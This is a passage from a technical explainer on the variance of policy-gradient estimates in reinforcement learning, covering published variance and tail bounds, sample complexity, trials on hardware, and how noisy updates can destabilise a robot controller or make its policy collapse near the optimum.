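The GPOMDP proof needs an extra step, because each reward now has its own sum of scores. Papini and colleagues split the discount γᵗ into two equal factors of γᵗᐟ² and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares. The rewards contribute at most R²(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). On the other side, the sum of scores up to step t contains t + 1 scores, and the cross terms vanish as before, so the scores contribute at most

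ξ₂ · Σₜ γᵗ(t + 1) = ξ₂ · [ 1 − γᵀ − Tγᵀ(1 − γ) ] / (1 − γ)²

The published bound then replaces the square bracket with 1, which makes the formula tidier and the bound larger.

The table below gives the bounds for ξ₂ = R = N = 1 and γ = 0.9. For comparison, it also gives the exact variance in the task where every step has reward 1 and every score has mean squared length 1.

| | T = 10 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
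| REINFORCE, bound | 424 | 10,000 |
| REINFORCE, exact for constant reward | 424 | 10,000 |
| GPOMDP, published bound | 651 | 1,000 |
| GPOMDP, bound before the simplification | 197 | 1,000 |
| GPOMDP, exact for constant reward | 130 | 526 |

At T = 10, the published bound is larger for GPOMDP than for REINFORCE, although GPOMDP typically has the smaller variance. This happens only because the last line of algebra replaces the square bracket with 1. In short trials the bracket is well below 1 (0.30 at T = 10), so the replacement more than triples the bound. In long trials the bracket is almost 1, so the replacement barely changes the bound. With γ = 0.9, the published GPOMDP bound is smaller than the REINFORCE bound from 14 steps onwards. The unsimplified GPOMDP bound is never larger than the REINFORCE bound, because t + 1 is never more than T.

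So anyone who used the published bounds to choose an estimator for a ten-step task would choose the wrong one for the constant-reward task. An upper bound limits how large the variance can be, but a large bound may only mean that the proof used loose inequalities.

As the trial length T grows, the REINFORCE bound grows without limit, while the GPOMDP bound levels off at ξ₂R²/(N(1 − γ)³). That limit still depends heavily on the discount factor, since raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 1,000.

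### Rewards without a ceiling

All these bounds need a limit R on the size of the reward. The cart example has no such limit, because the reward is −s₁² and the start state is normally distributed, so the reward can be arbitrarily negative. The same is true of every linear system with quadratic cost and normal noise. Han and Yang therefore use averages of the return in their bounds (Theorem 8), where Papini and colleagues use a fixed limit.

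If every component of the action has the same exploration noise σ, their bound on the part of the gradient that belongs to the controller's gains is

Var(ĝ) ≤ (2/σ²) · E[ ‖z‖² · ( ‖s_start‖² + ‖s_noise‖² ) · R(τ)² ]

Here z is the list of all exploration draws in the trial. The vector s_start contains the states the machine would pass through without exploration noise, and s_noise contains the deviations the noise causes. The expression in brackets is a polynomial in normal variables, so its average is finite and can be calculated.

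The bound follows from two inequalities. The sum of scores is a sum of products of noise and state, so Cauchy–Schwarz separates the noise from the states. The states are the sum of s_start and s_noise, and the squared length of a sum of two vectors is at most twice the sum of their squared lengths. The cart example without disturbances has only one step, so only the factor of 2 makes the bound loose. The bound is 215, and the exact variance is 106.

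In longer trials the bound is much looser, because Cauchy–Schwarz gives up the cancellation between scores from different steps. If the return were the same in every trial, the bound would be about 2T times too large. The matching bound for log σ, with m action components, is

Var(ĝ) ≤ T · E[ ( 2‖z‖⁴ + 2mT ) · R(τ)² ]

With one action component, 30 steps and a constant return, this bound is 990 times the true value.

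Han and Yang can compute the variance of these systems exactly, but they also use the bound because the exact multi-step formulas are too complicated to read. The bound shows that the size of s_start matters, which grows exponentially with T in an unstable loop. It also shows that with widely spread starting states and little exploration noise, the noise-to-signal ratio grows no faster than σ₀²/σ², as in the one-step case.

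### Neural policies and the fourth moment

For general nonlinear dynamics and a policy whose mean action μ(s) comes from a neural network, exact calculation is usually hopeless, and Han and Yang offer only an upper bound (Theorem 11). With a single action it reads

E[ ‖ĝ‖² | s₀ ] ≤ (√3·T/σ²) · √E[ R(τ)⁴ | s₀ ] · Σₜ √E[ ‖∇μ(sₜ)‖⁴ | s₀ ]

where ∇μ(s) is the derivative of the mean action with respect to the network's weights. The bound holds for a given start state, and averaging over start states removes that condition. Han and Yang assume only that the fourth moments (the averages of the fourth powers) of the return and of this derivative are finite. For log σ, the bound is a constant times √E[R(τ)⁴], and the constant depends on the system.

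Fourth powers appear because the proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to separate the return from the scores, whose relationship is unknown. The inequality squares quantities that the variance has already squared. The proof then adds the lengths of the scores as if they all pointed the same way. For a constant return and a derivative of constant length, the resulting bound is √3·T times that of Papini and colleagues, or 173 times for a trial of T = 100 steps.

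A bound based on the fourth moment of the return treats rare accidents more sensibly than one based on the worst return. Suppose the return is usually −1, but in one trial out of a thousand the robot falls and the return is −100. The worst-return bound contains 100² = 10,000, as if the robot fell every time. The fourth-moment bound instead contains the square root of the fourth moment, which is about 316. The actual mean square of the return is 11.

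This approach requires knowing the fourth moment, which can be hard to estimate from trials. In this example, almost all of it comes from the falls, and 300 trials have a 74 per cent chance of containing none, so an engineer who estimated it from those trials would most likely get 1. A designer can often calculate a ceiling on the reward from the reward formula before the machine has moved, which is a good reason to use the ceiling even though it is pessimistic.

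### From a variance bound to a guarantee about the error

A bound on the variance limits the average squared error of the gradient estimate. Safety arguments usually need a different kind of statement: with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no larger than some number. Chebyshev's inequality converts one into the other. If V is a bound on the variance of a one-trajectory estimate, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

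‖ĝ − ∇J(θ)‖ ≤ √( V / (δN) )

This bound holds for any distribution, so it has to allow for the worst one. Reducing δ by a factor of 100 makes the error bound ten times larger unless the number of trials also increases by a factor of 100.

An exponential tail bound is a stronger kind of result. It shows that the probability of an error falls exponentially with the square of the error's size, so δ enters only through a logarithm. Papini and colleagues write their version as

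‖ĝ − ∇J(θ)‖ ≤ ε(δ)/√N, with probability at least 1 − δ

and give the error function ε(δ) for both types of policy:

Gaussian: ε(δ) = (4MB/σ) · √( 14·d·log(6/δ) )

Softmax: ε(δ) = (4MB/κ) · √( 2·d·log(6/δ) )

Here d is the number of parameters and B depends on the estimator. For REINFORCE, B = RT(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), and for GPOMDP, B = R[1 − γᵀ − Tγᵀ(1 − γ)]/(1 − γ)².

The softmax proof is the simpler one. The length of a softmax score is at most 2M/κ, so the component of a one-trajectory estimate along any fixed direction in parameter space is at most 2MB/κ in size. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded independent quantities, then gives an exponential bound for that direction. To cover all directions, Papini and colleagues choose at most 6ᵈ directions such that every other direction is close to one of them, and divide the failure probability among them. The d and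 the 6 come from this step. Gaussian policies need a separate proof, which gives a larger constant, because their scores have no maximum length.

The table compares the two guarantees for GPOMDP with a Gaussian policy, one parameter, M = R = σ = 1, γ = 0.9 and T = 10. The Chebyshev column uses the unsimplified variance bound of 197. All errors are for a single trajectory, and using a batch of N trajectories divides them by √N.

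| Allowed failure probability δ | Error by Chebyshev | Error by ε(δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 63 | 991 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 444 | 1,336 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4,440 | 1,652 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 44,400 | 1,917 |

At ordinary confidence levels, the exponential bound is much weaker than the variance bound, and it becomes the better of the two only when δ is below about 1 in 12,000. Its constant B is large because it adds up the largest possible contributions from every step, whereas the variance bound uses the cancellation between scores. But a guarantee that covers thousands of updates can allow only a tiny failure probability for each one. Papini and colleagues choose batch sizes to provide such a guarantee, so they need the exponential bound's logarithmic dependence on δ.

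For softmax policies they also give a version that uses the measured variance V̂ of the batch (an empirical Bernstein bound):

‖ĝ − ∇J(θ)‖ ≤ √( 8dV̂·log(12/δ)/N ) + 14dWB·log(6/δ)/( 3(N − 1) )

where W is the largest possible length of a score. The worst case now appears only in the term on the right, which shrinks as 1/N, so in a large batch the measured variance decides the result. The right-hand term is still necessary, since it covers accidents that the batch happened not to contain. Gaussian policies cannot use this version because their scores have no maximum length.

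The exponential bound also rules out the heavy tails described earlier, at least for an estimator that uses fresh trials, a bounded reward and bounded features. Linear systems with quadratic cost fall between these two cases. Their gradient estimate is a fourth-degree polynomial in normal variables, so every moment is finite, but the probability of an error of size x falls roughly as exp(−c√x) for some constant c. This is much slower than the bound of Papini and colleagues requires, so ε(δ) does not apply.

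### Learned features, learned noise and baselines

The bounds of Papini and colleagues hold for a policy that is linear in fixed features. For a network, the length of ∇μ(s) replaces M, and it must stay below a single limit for all states and all weights for the policy to be smoothing. Papini and colleagues suggest activation functions with bounded derivatives, such as tanh, and leave the matter to future work. The designer would also have to limit the weights, because doubling the weights of the last layer doubles the derivative of μ with respect to the weights of the layer before it.

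Learning σ causes a similar problem. The constant ξ₂ = M²/σ² has no upper limit if the algorithm can make σ arbitrarily small. In Han and Yang's linear systems, the reward is highest without exploration noise (provided that every action carries a penalty), so successful learning pushes σ towards zero, and the bound grows without limit. Setting a fixed minimum for σ keeps the bound finite.

The variance bounds also assume no baseline. A constant baseline is easy to include, because the designer can subtract it from each reward before calculating R. If every reward lies between 9 and 11, then R = 11. Subtracting 10 from each reward reduces R to 1 and makes the bounds 121 times smaller. This does not change the gradient if all trials have the same length.

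If a trial can end early, the subtraction changes the task. Suppose the trial stops when the robot falls. With rewards near 10, a fall reduces the total reward by about 10 for every step the robot misses, but with rewards near 0 it barely changes the total. The subtraction, though intended to reduce the gradient's variance, would then remove most of the penalty for falling.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with REINFORCE*, allow a baseline that depends on the state. They study softmax policies with a separate parameter for every combination of state and action, and rewards between 0 and 1. Their analysis rests on a condition of the form

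E[ ‖ĝ‖² ] ≤ c₁ + c₂‖∇J(θ)‖²

with constants c₁ and c₂, where J includes a small extra term that keeps the policy from becoming deterministic. Any estimator with a bounded mean square satisfies it, with c₁ equal to that bound.

A variance bound limits the noise-to-signal ratio only weakly when the gradient is small. Dividing the condition by the squared gradient shows that the ratio is at most about c₁/‖∇J(θ)‖² + c₂, and the first term grows without limit as the gradient shrinks. In the worked example with T = 100, the GPOMDP bound of 1,000 limits the ratio to 10 where the true gradient has length 10, and to 100,000 where it has length 0.1.

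## How much does the variance cost in trials?

Averaging N independent trajectories divides the variance by N, so the typical error of the gradient estimate falls only as 1/√N. Halving the error takes four times as many trials. If the designer wants the typical error to be a fraction q of the length of the true gradient, the batch has to contain

N = NSR/q²

trajectories. In the one-step example the NSR is 10,002, so q = 0.5 takes about 40,000 trials. At ten seconds each, that is 111 hours of running for one update of one parameter. Subtracting a baseline of 10 lowers the NSR to 2, and the same accuracy then takes 8 trials, or 80 seconds.

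An error of half the gradient is a loose target. With one parameter and a roughly normal error, the estimate still has the wrong sign in about 2 per cent of batches. Reducing q from 0.5 to 0.1 would take a million trials (116 days) without the baseline and 200 with it.

### Large batches or many small steps

The algorithm doesn't have to know the gradient accurately before each update. It can also take many small steps along poor estimates and let the errors cancel over time. To compare the two approaches, we need the smoothness constant L, which bounds how fast the gradient of J can change as θ changes. For any update,

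J(θ + αĝ) ≥ J(θ) + α·∇J(θ)·ĝ − (L/2)·α²‖ĝ‖²

The middle term is the gain that the slope predicts, and the last term allows for curvature. Now average over the randomness in ĝ. The mean of ĝ is the true gradient, and its mean squared length is (1 + NSR/N)·‖∇J‖², so

expected gain ≥ α‖∇J‖² − (L/2)·α²·(1 + NSR/N)·‖∇J‖²

The step size that makes the right-hand side largest is α = 1/(L(1 + NSR/N)), and the expected gain is then at least

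‖∇J‖² / ( 2L(1 + NSR/N) )

With an exact gradient, the bracket would be 1. Noise therefore divides the guaranteed gain by 1 + NSR/N, and the step has to shrink by the same factor. Matching one exact step takes about 1 + NSR/N updates of N trials each, or N + NSR trials in total.

For the cart with a disturbance, the NSR is 242. Matching one exact step takes about 243 trials with one trial per update, and about 1,211 with batches of 969, which give q = 0.5. Small batches therefore need fewer trials, although reducing the batch size N further saves little once it is well below the NSR.

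The choice that needs fewer trials has the drawback of running 243 slightly different policies on the real machine instead of one or two. The calculation also applies only to the average gain, so any single update can still lower J. Guarantees about individual updates need much larger batches.

### Convergence rates

The same inequality gives the cost of a whole training run. Let V be a limit on the variance of a one-trajectory estimate and Δ the difference between the best possible performance and the starting performance. Run K updates with one trajectory each and a fixed step size no larger than 1/L. Adding up the inequality over all the updates gives

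average of E‖∇J‖² ≤ 2Δ/(αK) + LαV

The first term is what remains of the starting distance, and more updates reduce it. The second is the effect of the noise, and only a smaller step reduces it. The best compromise is a step size proportional to 1/√K, which makes the right-hand side 2√(2ΔLV/K). To bring this below ε², the algorithm needs

K = 8ΔLV/ε⁴

trajectories. With an exact gradient V is zero, α can be 1/L, and 2ΔL/ε² updates are enough.

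Yuan, Gower and Lazaric (2022), in *A general sample complexity analysis of vanilla policy gradient*, prove a rate of this form for plain policy gradient, with the number of trajectories growing in proportion to the variance bound and to 1/ε⁴. Their condition on the noise is looser than a fixed limit V. The mean square of the estimate may grow with the squared gradient, as in Zhang and colleagues' condition, and also with the distance from the best performance. A policy that performs badly may therefore have very noisy gradients without violating the assumption.

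Papers often quote the ε⁻⁴ rate as a property of REINFORCE. *Momentum-Based Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) points out that it does not come from Williams's 1992 paper. It follows from a general analysis of stochastic gradient descent that Ghadimi and Lan published in 2013. (Variance-reduced methods improve the exponent to ε⁻³ under further assumptions.)

Comparing rates between papers can mislead, because ε can stand for different things. In the derivation above, ε limits the length of the gradient, and the rate is ε⁻⁴. If ε limited the squared length, the same result would be written as ε⁻². *Physics-enhanced reinforcement learning for real-time optimal control of dynamical systems* (Tomasetto, Botteghi and colleagues, 2026) states that the number of updates grows as the variance divided by ε². This is the same rate as ours if its ε limits the squared length.

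| Quantity brought below ε | Trajectories needed, up to constants | Cost of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the gradient | ε⁻² | 4 times |
| Length of the gradient | ε⁻⁴ | 16 times |
| Shortfall from the best possible performance, with an extra assumption | ε⁻³ | 8 times |
| Average shortfall over all trials so far | ε⁻⁶ | 64 times |

The gradient can be small even when the policy performs poorly, because the policy may be at a local optimum or on a plateau. The extra assumption in the table rules this out by requiring, roughly, a large gradient wherever performance is far from optimal. Yuan and colleagues obtain the ε⁻³ rate under an assumption of this kind.

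The last row comes from Zhang and colleagues, who measure learning by regret, the sum over all trials so far of the difference between the best possible performance and the performance of the policy in use. They proved that the average regret goes to zero even with one trajectory per update, whereas earlier results left an error that only ever-larger batches could remove. Yuan and colleagues put the corresponding number of trajectories at about ε⁻⁶.

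Regret is a better measure for a physical machine than the size of the final gradient, because it includes the return lost to bad policies during learning. But rare accidents barely change average regret. One crash that reduces return by 100 units adds only 0.01 to the average over 10,000 trials.

These rates are upper bounds and can be far above the number of trials needed. For the cart with a disturbance, Δ = 0.25, L = 2 and V = 242 (if the variance never exceeds its starting value). The formula then gives 9.7 million trials to bring the gradient below 0.1, or about three years at ten seconds each. But with batches of 100 and a step size of 0.01, the typical gradient falls below 0.1 after about 120 updates, or 12,000 trials. The bound is so much higher partly because the formula uses the starting variance throughout and averages over the whole run, including the early updates, when the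 gradient is large. The bound must also hold for every function with the same L, whereas the cart's J is a simple parabola.

So the rates are a poor way to estimate how many trials a particular machine will need. They are more useful for predicting how that number changes. If a change to the task multiplies the variance by ten, the bound on the number of trials also grows tenfold.

### How well do gradient estimates agree?

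For a neural network on a complicated task, estimating the gradient twice from separate batches and comparing the directions is easier than measuring the NSR. The usual measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between the two estimates, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

With many parameters and errors spread over many directions, the cosine between two gradient estimates ĝ₁ and ĝ₂ from independent batches is about 1/(1 + NSR/N), and the cosine between one estimate and the true gradient is about 1/√(1 + NSR/N). This follows because the errors of the two batches are uncorrelated, so the mean of ĝ₁·ĝ₂ is ‖∇J‖², while the mean squared length of each estimate is (1 + NSR/N)·‖∇J‖².

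| NSR/N | Cosine between two estimates | Cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The first column is also q², so q = 0.5 in the top row. Two estimates can look almost unrelated even when each points noticeably uphill. In the third row, the guaranteed gain per update is a tenth of what an exact gradient would give.

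Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, made this comparison for PPO and for trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an older method that limits how far each update may move the policy. They estimated the gradient repeatedly, each time from about 2,000 state–action pairs, the usual amount for one update on the simulated robot tasks of the time. They compared the estimates with each other and with an approximation of the true gradient computed from far more data. Agreement was often poor and worsened as training went on.

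Two thousand state–action pairs amount to only two trials of 1,000 steps. Steps from the same trial are not independent, because they share a start state and each state depends on the ones before it.

The two algorithms still learned these tasks. This fits the calculation above, since small steps along poor estimates can improve the policy as long as the estimates point uphill on average. Simulation makes the extra steps practical. The study is eight years old and covers particular implementations, so its numbers shouldn't be applied to current systems. Its observation that the estimates get worse during training has held up better, and Han and Yang explain it as a rise in the NSR.

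### The last gains cost the most

The main test case was a double integrator with trials of 30 steps, and the policy's three parameters were two gains and log σ. Han and Yang mapped the exact NSR over these parameters, then ran three optimisers from the same starting policy. One followed the exact gradient. The other two, plain stochastic gradient steps and Adam (which keeps running averages of past gradients), used estimates from 1,024 trials per update.

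The NSR rose sharply as the policies approached the optimum. The exact-gradient run converged smoothly, while the two noisy runs were steady at first but began to oscillate once the NSR was large. On a physical machine, one of the 1,024-trial batches would take 2.8 hours at ten seconds per trial.

The same trend appeared in two systems whose dynamics contain squares or cubes of the state, with trials of 6 and 3 steps. The trials had to be this short because the exact calculation becomes too large at longer horizons. In both systems, the exact gradient led to the optimum, but the noisy optimisers sometimes got stuck where the NSR was high, even with 4,096 trials per update.

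The NSR rises near an optimum because the true gradient shrinks to zero and the noise need not shrink with it. In the double integrator, successful learning also pushes σ towards zero, which raises the NSR further.

With σ fixed at 0.1, the cart example isolates the effect of the shrinking gradient. The best θ is −1, which directs the cart to cover the whole distance in one move.

| θ | Shortfall from the best performance | NSR, no disturbance | NSR, with disturbance | Trials for q = 0.5, with disturbance | Time at 10 seconds each |
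|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 106 | 242 | 969 | 2.7 hours |
| −0.9 | 0.01 | 20 | 714 | 2,855 | 7.9 hours |
| −0.95 | 0.0025 | 28 | 2,466 | 9,864 | 27 hours |
| −0.99 | 0.0001 | 388 | 58,625 | 234,500 | 27 days |

Moving from −0.5 to −0.9 removes 96 per cent of the shortfall. At −0.99, an equally accurate gradient estimate takes about 240 times as many trials as it did at the start, and the remaining possible gain is only 0.0001.

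Without the disturbance, the NSR first falls and then rises as the policy improves. The cost falls, which makes the estimate less noisy, and for a while this outweighs the shrinking gradient. With the disturbance, some of the cost remains however good the policy is, so the variance levels off while the squared gradient keeps falling. Real machines have disturbances, so the second case is more realistic.

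A learner with a fixed batch size and step size eventually stops improving. With batches of 100 and a step size of 0.01, the disturbed cart's average shortfall settles at about 0.0006. Reducing that floor tenfold takes roughly ten times the batch size or a tenth of the step size, and with either change the final stretch of training needs about ten times as many trials.

The evidence that the NSR rises is weaker for neural policies. Han and Yang trained small networks on a linear system and a pendulum, again with 4,096 trials per update. The estimated NSR rose as the policies improved, and near the optimum it fluctuated together with performance. PPO showed similar joint fluctuations on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah. But these NSR values are estimated from sampled trials, and when Han and Yang tried this method on a system whose exact NSR they knew,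 it missed the trend, even with up to ten minutes of computing per update. The rise on the pendulum is plausible because it agrees with the exact results, but the individual values are not very reliable.

### Trials on real machines

The hours given so far don't include any time between trials. On hardware, a person or a device usually has to return the machine to its starting position before the next trial. If each reset takes twenty seconds, the 40,000 trials of the one-step example take 333 hours instead of 111.

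Trials on a real system wear out the hardware, which doesn't happen in simulation. Suppose a gripper lasts a million closures and closes ten times per trial. One batch of 40,000 trials would use up 40 per cent of its life. Wear also makes averaging less reliable, because the formula N = NSR/q² holds only if every trial comes from the same system. If the joints loosen during a long batch, the early and late trials in effect come from different machines, and collecting more trials doesn't remove the resulting error.

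Engineers have nevertheless run policy gradients on hardware. Kohl and Stone used them to tune the walk of Sony's Aibo robot dogs in *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2004). They varied 12 gait parameters at random, timed the resulting walks, and used the times to estimate which changes increased the speed. Learning took about three hours and just over 1,000 timed walks, shared among three robots. The robots walked back and forth between landmarks, so they needed no resets, and people only had to change the batteries.

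This was close to the best case for the method. There were only 12 parameters, each walk measured speed directly, and the randomness was in the parameters, as in PGPE. A neural network that sets joint movements at every step has thousands of parameters and a much noisier link between any one action and the result.

For such networks, a common solution is to run the policy gradient in simulation and transfer the finished policy to the machine. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI used PPO to train a robot hand to turn a block. Training took about three years of simulated experience in a fixed simulator, and about a hundred years when OpenAI randomly varied the simulator's physics and appearance so that the policy would also work on the real hand. A single physical hand could not have supplied even three years of experience, but OpenAI ran many simulated hands in parallel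 and generated the hundred years in about 50 hours.

Two other projects train on the machine itself, but they store past experience and use it many times to train a critic, which then guides the policy. *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) describes a four-legged robot that learned to walk in about 20 minutes of real-world training. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task for robot arms doing jobs such as precision assembly.

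These times can't be compared directly with the 111 hours of the one-step example, because the tasks and methods differ. They also leave out some of the human work. Luo and colleagues start from human demonstrations, and a person corrects the robot during training, so human work accounts for part of the saving in robot time. The critic's errors can also bias the updates, and more trials don't automatically correct that bias.

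If the physics is known, the learner can avoid much of the sampling. Tomasetto and colleagues argue that the variance of model-free estimates generally grows with the number of policy parameters, the length of the trial and the dimensions of the problem, making such methods extremely inefficient for large systems. Their algorithm instead differentiates through the equations of motion over short stretches of time and uses a neural network to predict how the final state of each stretch affects later costs. In numerical experiments on two problems of steering through unsteady flows, it needed far fewer interactions than PPO. However, it requires a differentiable model of the system, which is unavailable when no simulator is good enough.

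## How can a noisy update make a working system unsafe?

Suppose a robot arm already does its job and the learner is trying to improve the arm's policy. The learner runs a batch of trials, computes ĝ, adds α·ĝ to θ and starts the next batch with the new policy. Papini and colleagues point out that nobody can know the new policy's performance in advance. An engineer could estimate it from the old trials by importance sampling, but that adds another source of variance. So the first solid evidence of a bad update usually comes from running the bad policy on the machine.

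A noisy update can push a stable controller into instability. Suppose a machine has one state variable, and without control its deviation from the target grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step. A controller with a gain of −0.3 reduces this factor, F, to 0.9, which makes the loop stable. The exact gradient would move the gain by −0.02, but the sampling error in the update has a standard deviation of 0.1. The new F then has mean 0.88 and standard deviation 0.1, so about 12 per cent of updates push it above 1 and make the loop unstable. In an unstable loop, the noise-to-signal ratio (NSR) of the gradient estimate grows exponentially with the length of the trial, so the next update can't be relied on to restore stability.

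Noticing a bad update is often easier than avoiding one. In the one-step example, 100 trials measure the mean reward to within about 0.01, while the gradient estimate from the same trials is off by about 10. An engineer can therefore spot a drop in reward after one batch and restore the old parameters, but this doesn't repair a broken gripper. An increase in rare accidents is harder to spot than a drop in reward. If an update raises the chance of a fall from 1 in 1,000 trials to 1 in 100, there is still a 37 per cent chance that the next 100 trials will include no falls.

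### Dangerous actions and dangerous updates

A machine can be damaged during learning because a good policy happens to sample a dangerous action, or because an update has made the policy worse.

A Gaussian policy gives some probability to every action, however extreme. Suppose that any action more than four standard deviations above the mean drives a cart into a wall. About one action in 31,600 is that extreme, and a batch of 1,000 trials with 30 steps each has a 61 per cent chance of containing at least one. The danger would be the same if the learner knew the gradient exactly or never updated the policy. Gradient variance increases the danger only indirectly, because a noisier gradient estimate requires more trials and therefore more random actions.

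A bad update shifts the mean action in many states at once, and the shift affects every trial until the next update, even if the exploration noise is switched off. Gradient variance directly increases the risk of such an update.

Papini and colleagues, following a survey by García and Fernández, divide safety methods into those that steer exploration away from dangerous actions and those that constrain the optimisation. The first kind typically needs outside knowledge, such as human demonstrations or advice.

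The two hazards can also combine, because σ is often a learned parameter. A noisy update that raises σ makes all later actions more erratic.

### How often does an update point the wrong way?

In the one-step example, the estimate from N trials is roughly normal, with mean 1 (the true gradient) and standard deviation 100/√N. The chance that it is negative, so that the update lowers the mean reward, is:

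| Trials per update | No baseline | Baseline of 9 | Baseline of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 100 | 46% | 16% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 16% | practically 0 | 0 |

Without a baseline, an update from a batch of 100 trials is only slightly more likely to go the right way than the wrong way, and reducing the chance of a wrong-way update to 1 per cent takes about 54,000 trials. With a baseline of exactly 10, the mean reward, each one-trial estimate equals z² and can't be negative, so the chance is zero. If the reward itself contained some noise, the chance with 100 trials would be negligible instead of zero. But a baseline that is too low by 1 leaves a 16 per cent chance of a wrong-way update with 100 trials.

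The table omits the step size α because it changes the length of an update but not its direction. With no baseline, N = 100 and α = 0.01, each update adds 0.01 to θ on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. θ therefore follows a random walk with a slight upward drift. After 100 updates, there is about a 16 per cent chance that the mean reward is lower than at the start, and roughly a 7 per cent chance that it has fallen from 10 to 9 or lower at some point.

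Cutting α to 0.001 and running 1,000 updates covers the same distance on average but takes ten times as many trials. The chance of performance ever falling to 9 becomes practically zero, although 46 per cent of the updates still point the wrong way. Each wrong step is shorter, so the right ones cancel it before performance has fallen far.

### A good average does not protect a single update

When J curves, an update can also do harm by overshooting. The expected-gain inequality from the previous section, which follows from a result of Papini and colleagues, covers both problems. In terms of V, the variance of a one-trajectory estimate, it reads

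expected gain ≥ α‖∇J‖² − (Lα²/2)·( ‖∇J‖² + V/N )

The right-hand side is positive only if

α < 2 / ( L(1 + NSR/N) )

With an exact gradient, the step size limit would be 2/L. Sampling noise lowers this limit, and because the NSR tends to rise as the policy improves, a step size that is safe on average at the start of learning may not be safe later. The table shows this for the cart with a disturbance, using batches of 100 trials. The probabilities in the table are based on a normal distribution for the error of a batch.

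| θ | Largest α with a guaranteed average gain | Chance that the update points the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.29 | 26% |
| −0.9 | 0.12 | 35% |
| −0.95 | 0.039 | 42% |
| −0.99 | 0.0017 | 48% |

The cart's J is a parabola, so the inequality is exact, and any step size above the limit makes the policy worse on average. A fixed α of 0.01 is well below the limit at first but far above it at θ = −0.99. The limit falls to 0.01 at about θ = −0.975, where the learner in the previous section stopped improving and began to wander around the optimum.

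Papini and colleagues say that most reinforcement learning algorithms are known for policy oscillation, meaning that performance rises and falls during learning. An algorithm that ends with an excellent policy may therefore have run unsafe ones earlier.

At θ = −0.5 with α = 0.01, updates raise J on average, but about a quarter of them lower it. This hardly matters for the cart, since a typical bad update lowers J by about 0.01 and the next few recover the loss. Such updates are a normal part of learning and mostly harmless. They become dangerous if the steps are long or if a small change in θ can cause a large drop in performance, as it does near the edge of stability.

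Suppose an update raises J by 1 with probability 0.99 and lowers it by 50 with probability 0.01. The expected gain is 0.49, but over 100 such updates there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one drop of 50. If a drop of 50 means a wrecked arm, the gains from the other updates don't make up for it.

An update can also raise J while making the robot less safe, because J is an average over trials. If an ordinary trial returns −1 and a fall returns −100, raising the chance of a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 lowers J by only about 0.9. A slight gain in speed could easily outweigh that, so the update can count as an improvement even with an exact gradient, unless the reward penalises falls heavily enough.

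### Collapse near the optimum

A single noisy step in the wrong direction can do harm, and the damage can last longer if the step also makes later gradient estimates noisier.

Han and Yang observed this on one of the simulated systems from the previous section, whose dynamics contain the square of the state:

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + 0.05·(−sₜ² + aₜ), with reward −s² − a²

The policy had three parameters to learn, θ₁, θ₂ and log σ, and its mean action was θ₁s + θ₂s². The earlier runs used 4,096 trials per update and an Adam learning rate of 0.001. For the collapse experiment, Han and Yang used 64 trials per update and a learning rate of 0.01, so each update changed the parameters more and was based on much less data.

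The policy had nearly reached the optimum when a single inaccurate gradient estimate pushed log σ down. The NSR then rose sharply, and performance collapsed.

The smaller σ makes the gradient estimates for θ₁ and θ₂ noisier, so the next updates move them almost at random. The true gradient pushes σ even lower instead of restoring it.

To test whether sampling error caused the collapse, Han and Yang repeated the experiment with a larger batch and with the exact gradient. The policy took longer to collapse with the larger batch and didn't collapse with the exact gradient. This is strong evidence that sampling error was the cause, because using the exact gradient removes the sampling noise and leaves the task unchanged. They could compute the exact gradient only because the system is so small and its equations are known. The same check would be impossible on a robot without a simulator.

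Adam limits how far a single bad estimate can move a parameter. It keeps a running average of recent gradients, called the momentum, and divides it by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the usual settings, the first average mostly reflects the last 10 or so updates and the second the last 1,000. However large one estimate is, it can move a parameter by at most about 3.2 times the learning rate immediately, and by about 32 times in total as the momentum decays. With a learning rate of 0.01, the total change in log σ is at most about 0.3, which reduces σ by 27 per cent. If Han and Yang used these settings, one bad estimate probably started the collapse and later updates completed it.

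They also prove a theorem about escape from small values of σ. It concerns a learner that updates σ itself by plain stochastic gradient steps:

σ_new = σ − η·( g(σ) + noise )

where η is the step size and g is the exact gradient of the quantity to be minimised. The theorem assumes that g is continuous at zero, that g(0) = 0, and that the mean square of the noise is at least c/σ² for some constant c > 0. Then for any radius R, however large, there is a small enough δ such that whenever σ is within δ of zero, the next value has a positive probability of being further than R from zero.

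The proof is by contradiction. To move σ beyond R, the noise must exceed a fixed size. If it never did, its mean square would be bounded. But the mean square is at least c/σ², which exceeds any bound once σ is small enough, so the noise must sometimes be large enough to move σ beyond R.

The theorem proves the probability is positive but doesn't give a rate. With c = 1 and σ = 0.001, the mean square of the noise is at least a million. Noise of ±1,000 in every update satisfies that, and so does noise that is zero except for a jump of ±1,000,000 once in a million updates. With the first kind of noise, a learner would become unsafe almost at once, while with the second it might run for years without trouble.

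The theorem also doesn't describe the experiment, in which the learner adjusted log σ, whose gradient noise levels off as σ shrinks, and Adam limited the length of each step. In the experiment σ collapsed towards zero, whereas the theorem is about σ jumping away from zero. Such a jump would be dangerous on a machine because the next actions would be highly random. Han and Yang list a formal account of how the NSR leads to instability as an open question.

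### Other causes of collapse

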